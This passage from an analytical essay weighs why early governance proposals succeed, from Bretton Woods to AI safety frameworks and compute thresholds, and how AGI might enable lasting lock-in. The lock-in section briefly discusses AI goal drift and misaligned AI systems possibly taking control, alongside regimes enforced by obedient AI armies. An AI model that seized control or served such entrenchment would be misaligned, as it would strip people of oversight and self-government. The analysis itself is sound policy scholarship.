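The UN's seabed mining rules show more directly that support from a third of the world's countries is not enough. The Law of the Sea Convention's first 60 ratifications came from almost exactly a third of the UN's members, but most industrial countries stayed out until negotiators rewrote the mining rules. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has more than 70 members, over a third of the world's countries, and none of them has nuclear weapons. A third may look like a threshold if only successful campaigns are studied, because every successful norm has to pass it.

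Drafters can plan for this. The ozone treaty of 1987 could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Every UN member has now ratified it. In the Policy Options review, Luck complains that commissions too often address their reports to the UN instead of the governments that have to act, and that they leave out American conservatives, whose objections they will meet later anyway.

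Some proposals don't need a coalition. The British Parliament adopted the 14-day limit on its own, and other countries copied it without a treaty. A coalition matters most when a proposal works only if particular countries take part, as with arms control.

### A shortage of rival ideas

Rival ideas are worked-out alternatives to the old policy that are available to decision-makers when they choose. If there is only one, people who agree that the old policy has failed can easily agree on what to do next. If there are several, those people may split into factions, and the old policy can survive even though most people dislike it.

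The political scientist Jeffrey Legro used this reasoning in 2000 to explain why the United States kept its distance from other countries' security problems after the First World War but not after the Second. In his account, national thinking changes only after events discredit the old idea and people then agree on a replacement. Agreement is easier when one alternative stands out and seems to work. According to Jackson and Nexon's summary in *Whence Causal Mechanisms?* (2001), the old policy still had important defenders after 1918, and few influential people wanted to abandon it. By 1945, events such as Pearl Harbor had discredited it, and its critics were numerous and influential.

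Jackson and Nexon doubt that the two stages can be separated, because people rarely consider an idea discredited until they have an alternative to compare it with. They also note that by Legro's own account there were two alternatives after 1945. Some Americans wanted to defend Europe because of its strategic position, and others wanted to revive Woodrow Wilson's internationalism. Both groups could support the same policies, so having two ideas helped them build a larger coalition. This suggests that the number of ideas matters less than whether their supporters can work together.

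The negotiations over the postwar monetary system are a good test because they began with two detailed, competing plans. John Maynard Keynes started writing his for the British Treasury in 1941, and Harry Dexter White wrote one for the US Treasury soon afterwards. Their governments published both in April 1943, and French and Canadian officials added their own within months.

Keynes proposed a clearing union, a kind of bank for central banks, with its own currency called bancor. A country that imported more than it exported could overdraw its account, and a country with large and persistent surpluses would have to pay charges. Both would then have a reason to correct the imbalance. White proposed a fund of about $5 billion, into which members would pay gold and their own currencies in advance, with tighter limits on borrowing. Keynes's plan allowed overdrafts of about $26 billion in total,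 and the United States, as the main exporter after the war, would have had to supply most of that credit.

Despite the rivalry, 44 countries agreed on a text at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. They created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), with $8.8 billion, and a bank for reconstruction that became the World Bank. The United States would contribute $2.75 billion of the fund's money. The fund followed White's design much more closely than Keynes's. Countries would keep their exchange rates fixed to the dollar or gold but could change them to correct a serious imbalance.

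Keynes and White found it easier to agree because both wanted to avoid a return to the 1930s and so sought similar results. Katzenstein and Kirshner write in *The Downfall of the American Order?* that the founders of the postwar economic order had the ruins of the old one in mind. Most of the remaining disputes between Keynes and White were about amounts of money and obligations, on which negotiators can compromise. Agreement was also easier because the United States held most of the world's monetary gold and Britain badly needed American loans, so the Americans usually got their way when the two sides could not compromise.

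A rival proposal does not always prevent a settlement. It is a much greater obstacle when the two proposals are incompatible and the rival's sponsor can block the other proposal. Gromyko's plan for atomic energy was this kind of rival to Baruch's, because each side wanted the other to give something up first.

Keynes's concern about surplus countries partly survived in the IMF's founding agreement. The agreement let the fund declare a currency scarce if too many members wanted to borrow it, and other countries could then restrict their purchases from the country that issued it. White had put a similar clause in his own draft, which surprised Keynes. The fund has never used the scarce-currency clause.

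The exchange-rate rules did not last either. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. But the IMF, which was meant to run those rules, became entrenched. It still exists and has taken on other work, mainly lending to countries in financial trouble.

An early proposal can fail even without rivals, because decision-makers can always choose to do nothing. The Foresight Institute published guidelines for self-replicating machines when hardly anyone else was writing rules for them, and governments ignored the guidelines.

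### Timing

A proposal with official support and no serious rival can still wait for decades. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained this in 1984 with three "streams" that flow mostly independently. The first is problems that people want the government to solve, the second is solutions that experts have developed, and the third is political events such as elections and changes in public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together for a short time. Experts often develop solutions before anybody has the matching problem, and people who write proposals in advance do roughly the same thing on purpose.

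*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews what later researchers have added. A disaster is more likely to open a window if its causes are clear, the public already cares and organised groups are ready to act. Some researchers also distinguish the window in which a subject reaches the agenda from the one in which a government decides. Experts and campaigners can get a hearing in the first, but decisions usually depend on party leaders who can assemble a majority. The world federalists got their proposal onto the agenda in 1949 but never reached a window for decision.

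Signé also reports Schiff's (2024) finding that public attention to AI on social media influenced how much attention the US Congress paid to it, but only when people were discussing its economic effects, not its ethics. This fits Leicht's expectation that voters will first push politicians to act on jobs.

Timing explains much of how Evans's commissions fared. Brundtland's group was working when a chemical leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people and the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and Brundtland became prime minister again in its final year. An earlier commission under Olof Palme argued in 1982, at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, that the superpowers could be secure only together. Western governments paid little attention, but Evans thinks the commission influenced Mikhail Gorbachev a few years later through one of its members, the Soviet adviser Georgi Arbatov. If so, the idea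 survived bad timing because it had a supporter inside a government.

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for writing proposals before anyone wants them. He wrote in 1982 that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives available until politicians had no choice but to use them. Friedman had published an essay in favour of floating exchange rates in 1953, 20 years before governments adopted them.

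That example supports him only in part. Campbell (2002) reviews research on how ideas influence policy, including findings that governments abandon a way of thinking when they face problems for which it has no clear solution. In the 1970s, high inflation together with slow growth and unemployment put fixed exchange rates under severe pressure. But finance ministers first agreed on a new set of fixed rates, in December 1971, and let currencies float, as Friedman had proposed, only after those had failed too. Friedman also had an ally in George Shultz, a former colleague at the University of Chicago, who became Treasury Secretary in 1972. His idea was not only available but also had official support, and the markets had made fixed rates very expensive to maintain.

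Governments may also drop an idea once the crisis has passed. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, backed heavy public spending to fight the financial crisis, which was Keynes's old remedy for a slump. Most of these governments did not keep the policy for long, and in June 2010 the richer members promised to halve their deficits by 2013.

People also cannot easily tell when a window is about to open. Wertheim (2019) describes how Quincy Wright, a leading American political scientist of the time, privately predicted that international organisation would be of secondary importance for decades. By the end of 1942, American officials were already planning a new international organisation.

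### The cases scored

The table scores eleven proposals on these conditions. "Consent" means everyone who could make the proposal fail agreed to it. "No blocking rival" means no incompatible alternative had a strong sponsor.

| Proposal | Uptake | Consent | No blocking rival | Policy window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF agreement (1944) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fund survives; fixed rates ended by 1973 |
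| UN Charter (1945) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entrenched |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Yes | No | No | Yes | American policy, never a treaty |
| Chicago world constitution (1948) | No | No | No | Closing | Not adopted |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No crisis | Still shapes decisions |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Yes | No | No | No | Almost no effect |
| 14-day limit (1984) | Yes | Yes | No | No crisis | Entrenched |
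| Seabed mining rules (1982) | Yes | Not until 1994 | No | No | Rewritten |
| Commission on Global Governance (1995) | Little | No | No | Apparently | Mostly ignored |
| Nanotechnology guidelines (2000) | No | Not sought | Yes | No | Not adopted |
| Responsibility to protect (2001) | Yes, from 2004 | For a weaker text | Yes | Yes | Endorsed, unevenly applied |

Institutional uptake looks necessary for a proposal to stick. Seven of the eight proposals that had it became law, a treaty or UN policy, and none of the three without it did. But this is partly true by definition, because a government can hardly adopt a text that no official has worked on. The Baruch Plan and the Moon Agreement are more informative, because they achieved so little with uptake alone.

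Adopted proposals had a real effect only when the countries they depended on consented. The Moon Agreement and the original seabed rules both became treaties without the consent of the countries that could reach the Moon or pay for mining, and neither worked as written. A proposal that depends on particular countries probably needs their consent as much as it needs uptake. Consent is also harder to get, and a drafter may have to give up the most ambitious parts of a plan to get it.

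The other two conditions help but are neither necessary nor sufficient. The 14-day limit became law although many members of Parliament had backed a rival proposal to ban embryo research completely. Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty without an immediate crisis. The Baruch Plan had a clear opportunity after Hiroshima, and the nanotechnology guidelines had no rival, but neither became international law.

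The conditions may also work only in combination. Schneiberg (2005), in *Combining New Institutionalisms*, studied how American property insurance changed in the 1950s from an industry run by associations to one with price competition. He found that the change required market failures, a loss of legitimacy and new models for organising the industry, all at the same time, followed by political decisions that allowed the alternatives. If early proposals are similar, it may make little sense to ask which condition matters most.

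### How much of this is hindsight?

If uptake had nothing to do with adoption, a split as clean as the one in the table would occur by chance only about 2.4% of the time. There are 330 ways to choose which seven of the eleven proposals succeed, and only eight of them draw all seven from the eight proposals with uptake. This result means very little here because the cases are well known and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended, although it would be fairly strong evidence in a proper experiment.

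Some of the scores would have been different if they had been assigned at the time. In early 1997, many diplomats would have called the United States indispensable to a landmine ban. After the ban spread without it, it was easy to say that other states had been the critical ones. The policy windows are even more doubtful. Superpower relations were improving in the mid-1960s, so anyone who believed that every success needs a window could easily find one for the Outer Space Treaty. The end of the Cold War looked like an excellent moment for new international rules, but the Commission on Global Governance failed.

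The definition of a rival has the same weakness. The original version counted any worked-out alternative, so the IMF would score "no". The narrower version counts only incompatible plans with a strong sponsor, and it fits Bretton Woods only because it was changed to fit that case. Campbell complains that research on ideas in politics often does a poor job of showing how an idea caused a policy, and a table of yes and no answers does not solve that problem.

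Uptake is the easiest condition to judge in advance, because people can see whether an official body has assigned staff to a proposal. Consent is harder to judge, but governments often state their objections openly. Both can already be assessed for undecided proposals, such as the UN's draft principles on space resources. A working group is handling the draft, but at least one country that plans a lasting presence on the Moon opposes any new binding agreement. Based on these conditions, the likely result by the 2027 deadline is a non-binding text at most. If governments, including those of the countries able to mine the Moon, sign a binding treaty on lunar mining by then, consent was either easier to get or less important than these eleven cases suggest.

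## What happened to early AI governance proposals

AI governance allows a fairer test than those eleven cases, because researchers compiled long lists of proposals in 2023, before anyone could know which would succeed. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveys experts on 50 practices that the leading AI companies might follow.

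### Seven models for an international body

In this table, a model counts as adopted if governments have created a new international body or forum that mainly does that job. It counts as partly adopted if a new body does a small share of the job or serves only one region.

| Model | Closest result | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | UN scientific panel on AI | Adopted |
| Building political consensus | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Adopted |
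| Coordinating regulation | A network of national AI safety institutes, which compares testing methods | In part |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | None | Not adopted |
| Responding to emergencies | None | Not adopted |
| Joint research | A European Union pilot that pools research money and computing | In part |
| Sharing benefits | Current AI, a partnership that funds AI in the public interest | In part |

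Governments adopted two of the seven models fully, three in part and two not at all. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents from news reports, which a generous coder might count as a small step towards emergency response.

The adoption rate is much lower for individual proposals. Maas and Villalobos describe about six proposals for scientific bodies and another six for political forums. If all twelve count as adopted because the two UN bodies exist, the rate is about a quarter of the 49 proposals. If only one proposal counts for each body, the rate is 4%. None of the 49 seems to exist in the form proposed.

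Governments adopted none of the more than a dozen proposals for enforcement that the review describes, even though it calls such proposals "particularly widespread and prevalent". The scientific panel was the second attempt at such a body. In 2018, France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, but ended up with a looser partnership.

### Ten practices from the expert survey

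Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take their survey in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. On average, 85% agreed that companies should follow each practice. The next table shows every fifth item from the published list, which is ordered from strongest to weakest agreement.

A practice counts as adopted if a law in at least one major jurisdiction requires the main part of it. It counts as partly adopted if the law requires only a weaker version, or if only an official code or some companies' own policies cover it. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance, and two American state laws on frontier models (the most capable models at any given time).

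| Practice | Experts who agreed | Closest result | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders attack a model to find its flaws before release | 98% | EU law requires such tests; the code asks for outsiders, with exceptions | In part |
| Report safety incidents | 96% | Required in the EU and California | Adopted |
| Guard against espionage | 97% | General security duties | In part |
| Share security information | 92% | A voluntary agreement among leading companies | In part |
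| Match the security of intelligence agencies | 88% | No company has committed to it | Not adopted |
| Check customers' identities | 87% | Some companies, for some models | In part |
| Track every copy of a model | 77% | The EU code asks for a register | In part |
| Avoid hype | 86% | None | Not adopted |
| Treat internal use like a public release | 78% | California requires reports on the risks of internal use | In part |
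| Notify rival companies before a release | 42% | None | Not adopted |

Of the ten practices, one was adopted, six were adopted in part and three were not adopted. The sample is so small that judging one practice differently would change a share by ten percentage points. Even so, partial adoption was clearly the most common result, unlike among the blueprints of the 1940s.

Two features of the list made success easier. Schuett and his co-authors took some of the 50 statements from what companies were already doing or planning, so later laws partly codified existing practice. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the practices more strongly than academics did, which suggests that the organisations whose consent mattered had few objections.

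Expert agreement did not predict adoption well, except for the proposals with the least support. More experts supported security as strong as an intelligence agency's than supported tracking copies of a model, but that level of security is extremely expensive, while tracking copies is mostly record-keeping.

Some popular practices took years to become law. Almost every expert wanted outside auditors to examine models before release, but the first state laws on frontier models did not require this. In 2026 Illinois passed a bill requiring independent audits of some large developers (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). By mid-September California's governor had also signed legislation on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

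### Company policies that became law

Schuett and his co-authors sketched a simple model of how such practices become law, in which companies experiment, the best practices spread, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. One idea from 2023 nearly followed this path, except that legislators did not wait for the standards bodies.

In 2023, a small nonprofit that tests AI models, now called METR, promoted the idea that companies should promise in advance what they will do if their models become dangerous. If tests show that a model has a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. The policy defined the next safeguards in detail and left the later ones mostly blank,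 much as the Moon Agreement had postponed the rules for mining.

OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) reported that twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI on its devices.

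Governments then made the policies compulsory. The EU's July 2025 code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. California enacted a similar duty in SB 53 that September, and New York did so in the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic (2026) counts these laws among its policy's successes. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for all three. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose staff also ran the expert survey.

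SB 53 is also a clear case of partial survival. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had written SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The new law kept the earlier bill's safety frameworks and whistleblower protections but dropped its requirements for outside audits and for a way to shut a model down.

Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of the original idea. Until February 2026, it described its policy as a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by foreign governments is now one of the industry recommendations.

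Anthropic gives several reasons. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became obvious, but the American government mostly had not. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have triggered a costly pause.

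Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that the company's employees had never said they would follow the policy only if competitors did the same. The policy's earlier versions partly support the critics. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and a later version also allowed it if any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise had been conditional for some time before Anthropic dropped it, but it was much firmer at the start.

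METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A policy revised this often is far from entrenched. The state laws do little to slow such revisions. California requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law now requires companies to have a framework, but they still decide most of what goes into it.

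### Compute thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need some way to identify them. Most have used training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

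President Biden's executive order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. When President Trump revoked the order, the same threshold was already in other policy drafts.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
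| US export rule for AI models (January 2025) | 10^26 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

No technical fact makes 10^26 the point at which models become dangerous, so it is very unlikely that the number was chosen independently for five American texts. Three of the five failed or were withdrawn within about a year and a half, but the number remained in use afterward.

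Critics have attacked these thresholds from the beginning. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and methods let developers get more capability from less compute. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. The DeepSeek base model that made the bill's cost threshold look outdated used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Companies can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which doesn't increase its training compute.

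Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, with the same 10^26 compute threshold, a year after his veto, probably because the alternatives were worse. A company can estimate compute before it starts training, and the threshold spares nearly all small firms. Testing directly for dangerous capabilities would measure risk better, but Anthropic's experience shows that the results are hard to interpret. Defenders of compute thresholds, such as the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommend them only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

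A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4). A threshold that no known model had crossed in 2023 would therefore cover most leading models a few years later, without legislators deciding to expand its coverage. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold by itself. In California, a state agency will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

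### An atomic energy agency for AI

In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The new agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and limit how companies could use them. Others proposed an agency that would approve every large training run, or an international register of advanced chips.

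Some critics in Maas and Villalobos's review quickly objected that governments would never agree to such intrusive inspections, even if the technology for them existed. Others pointed out that the atomic agency received some of its main inspection powers only in 1997, forty years after it opened, which would be much too slow for AI.

Guterres set up an advisory body in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and suggested considering an agency later if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and must write a yearly report that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. That wording closely follows the motto of the UN's climate panel, so the drafters probably borrowed more from that panel than from any proposal about AI.

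The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2. It could not stop the panel, because scientists can review published research without American permission. An inspection agency, which also had support inside the UN, would have to enter data centres in the United States and China, so either country could make it useless by refusing.

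The Carnegie Endowment predicted in March 2024 that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one. So far, that has been right.

### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped in response. A conditional pause was far more acceptable. Within weeks, 92% of the experts in the survey agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would do so.

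Governments also delayed some AI projects in 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that the Trump administration had recently restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national-security grounds. Dozens of cities paused data centre construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which was vetoed, and a similar bill in New York was awaiting the governor's decision in July. These actions are hard to trace to the letter because national security and local planning are quite different from the reasons given in it.

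### Bills in the American states

State legislatures offer the best data on how often proposed AI rules are adopted, because several organisations count every bill. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| Year | Introduced | Enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2026 | 1,561 by March | 109 by 1 July | About 7% so far |

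The rate in the 2026 row is rough because it combines MultiState's (2026) count of bills with Babwah Brennen's count of laws. The final number of laws will be higher because California usually enacts its bills in the autumn. Babwah Brennen counted 121 AI laws enacted by the states by 1 July 2025, so the number of laws has changed much less than the number of bills. Legislators can apparently pass only a limited number of AI laws a year, however many they propose.

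The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a tracker that had counted just over 800 bills by 20 March, about half of MultiState's number. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, and 20 of them (9.5%) had become law or passed both chambers.

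Even the lowest of these rates is higher than the 3.5% for Congress, but most of the new laws are modest. Of the 144 from 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), 22 applied only to public bodies and 27 contained no requirements. The remaining 28 set specific duties for private developers or users of AI. Only two, in California and New York, dealt with the safety of frontier models.

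### What has already changed

Nothing on either list is entrenched yet. The oldest surviving rules are about two years old, and several early choices did not last that long. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in 2024, then cut it back heavily in 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, says such broad frameworks have lost ground to narrower rules on particular products and uses. Biden's executive order and Anthropic's promise to pause are also gone. The record so far gives little support to the fear that the first AI rules would be impossible to undo.

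The duty to write a safety framework is the early proposal most likely to become entrenched. Companies have begun to adapt to it, and Anthropic now keeps a separate document solely to comply with these laws. Complying also costs little, so few people have a strong reason to campaign for repeal. If the duty lasts, it may be because few people pay attention to it, as with most of the old state policies in Freitas-Groff's study.

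Congress could still override the state laws. The Trump administration has tried to weaken them since December 2025, when an executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. This pressure may have discouraged some legislatures, since only 29 states had passed AI laws in 2026 by July, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But the frontier AI laws in California and New York survived, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green considers a federal override unlikely in the near term (*AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*, 2026).

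The framework duty might also last in a form that achieves little. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies have similar freedom under the state laws. A future legislature that wanted to require specific safeguards would then have to persuade companies to give up a system that suits them. The audits in the Illinois bill are an early attempt to add an outside check before self-assessment becomes entrenched.

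## Whether the historical record applies to very fast AI progress

Most of the treaties, laws and constitutions in the historical record come from periods when people had months or years to negotiate, and when those who defended a rule eventually retired or died. An intelligence explosion could change both conditions. People would have less time to look for alternatives, a handful of leaders might make the main decisions, and AI could help keep institutions in place, so early proposals might become entrenched more often than before. But AI also makes rival plans easy to write, and events may make old plans irrelevant while leaders are too busy to read them.

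These arguments mostly concern different factors in the formula for entrenchment. Technology that preserves institutions raises the chance that an adopted rule persists, while easier drafting lowers the chance that governments adopt any particular proposal. About 80% of the narrowly passed state policies lasted a century, so even perfect persistence would raise their chance of lasting by only a quarter. For national constitutions, about a fifth of which reach the age of 50, the chance could rise fivefold. The chance of adoption has no comparable limit on how far it could fall. The change in adoption therefore probably matters more for a single proposal, but persistence matters more for the world as a whole, because governments will adopt some rules in any case.

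### Institutions that do not age

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any goal for millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to build one.

Such an institution would first need a lasting record of what its founders wanted. People who write an ordinary constitution leave only a text, and nobody can ask them about cases they did not foresee. An AI could learn the founders' views in enough detail to answer such questions. Storing copies of the AI in many places, with software to correct errors, would make accidental changes extremely unlikely.

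The institution would also have to keep the same goal. Human officials have their own ambitions, whereas designers could in principle build AI systems to pursue only the founders' goal. If one of these systems seemed to have changed with experience, the institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original and ask for its judgement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. He thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty.

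Finally, the institution would have to defeat its enemies. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could afford enough loyal AI systems to watch for anyone building a rival power.

The second requirement is the least certain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI reliable goals, and that they cannot rule out every way those goals might drift. They add that failure would probably not bring back normal politics, because AI systems with the wrong goals might take control instead.

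The last requirement, a single dominant power or agreement among most of the major powers, limits what the argument can show about early proposals. The Baruch Plan and the world constitutions never met it. AI could preserve a settlement once somebody had reached or imposed one, but it would not make governments consent to a draft they dislike.

Past instability is still weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers refused orders, but a regime with an army of obedient machines would not face that risk. New technology has also upset old orders, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread, but this would stop once people had invented everything important. The death of leaders may matter less than one would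 expect. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that the current one will end soon. His reasons for expecting that depend on AGI arriving soon and causing very fast technological development.

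### From ten years to forty

Leaders seeking permanent rule would not need the technology for it at the start. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it is probably already achievable.

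Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on how its risk of failure changes. If the risk stayed at 10% a stage, the regime would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but it would still fall eventually. If the risk started at 10% and halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Escape velocity in the full sense therefore requires leaders to keep getting better at holding power. A regime that does not improve could still last longer than any government in history, because each stage is twice as long as the one before.

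Rulers have long used their first years in power to try to stay there, yet most constitutions have ended early. The argument therefore depends on AI helping incumbents more than their rivals. Loyal AI soldiers would do that, but only if one group controlled nearly all of them.

Leaders might also start down this path without wanting to rule forever. If AI made wars and shifts of power happen many times faster, they would face several in a single lifetime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that leaders might have to make society much more stable just to survive. Much of the effort, such as building a system to enforce international agreements, would come at the beginning, so extending that stability for another few centuries might take little more.

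If this is right, the temporary arrangements at the start of an intelligence explosion could matter more than any ambitious constitution. A rule about who controls the most capable AI for one year could determine who writes the rules after that. Few plans for a world after AGI cover that first year in much detail.

### Less time and fewer people

The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed 15 months after Columbus returned. *Carving up the future*, an essay that recommends writing seed documents, suggests that comparable decisions about AI might take 15 days. Negotiators working that fast would find few finished alternatives to choose from. The essay mentions a contest for descriptions of hopeful futures with AI, in which only 3 of the 49 entries included superintelligence.

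But speed also leaves institutions no time to take up a new proposal. British officials worked on the 14-day limit for six years before it became law. Nobody could do the same in 15 days for a draft that a think tank had just posted on its website. Speed would help proposals that already had a sponsor inside a government or an AI company, and probably hurt all the others.

A smaller group of decision-makers would have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought warn that only the leaders of AI companies, or influential people in one country, might have access to superintelligent advice. Such a group could adopt a text in an afternoon and drop it the next day, whereas the UN space committee has trouble agreeing on its own report. An outside author would have fewer people to persuade but would be less likely to reach any of them, unless one of them already knew the author.

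### When anyone can draft a treaty

The case for seed documents assumes that good texts are scarce. AI can already draft a treaty in minutes, and a future negotiator could ask for twenty versions, each adjusted to what the other side said that morning. If only one of 1,000 equally good drafts can be adopted, their average chance of adoption is at most 0.1%.

But negotiators may not use this help. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British officials in sensitive jobs could not easily use the most powerful public models, and that officials choose advisers largely for loyalty, ideology and personal acquaintance. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* gave further reasons to doubt that AI will do all the strategic work in time. AI's engineering skills may improve faster than its conceptual ones, outsiders may not have the best tools, and people need time to get used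 to new ideas.

The most important of these reasons seems to be that people need time to get used to ideas. AI makes writing easier, but it does not give a minister years of familiarity with a proposal or prove that allies will accept it. A text that several governments have already discussed would keep this advantage over a better one that AI wrote overnight. Early proposals might also influence AI-written drafts, because AI systems learn from published text. Parts of a forgotten plan could then survive in later rules without anyone being able to trace them.

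Early plans would also go out of date faster. If a decade contained a century of technological change, a two-year-old plan would be as outdated as a 20-year-old plan normally is. Details would be affected most, as with seabed mining, where governments dropped the production limits but kept the principle of common heritage.

Legislators' attention would probably stay scarce even if drafting bills took no effort. The number of AI bills in American states has grown quickly, but the states have passed roughly the same number of AI laws each year. AI could at least make it easier to repeal old rules that survive through inattention, since a campaigner could use it to search the statute books for harmful ones and draft the bills. Legislators would still have to find time to vote on them.

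Very fast AI progress seems likely to lower the average proposal's chance of adoption but raise it for the few proposals that powerful institutions have already taken up. How long adopted rules last would depend on whether anyone gains enough control over AI to enforce them. If nobody does, rapid change could easily make these rules less durable than past ones.

### Whether to publish

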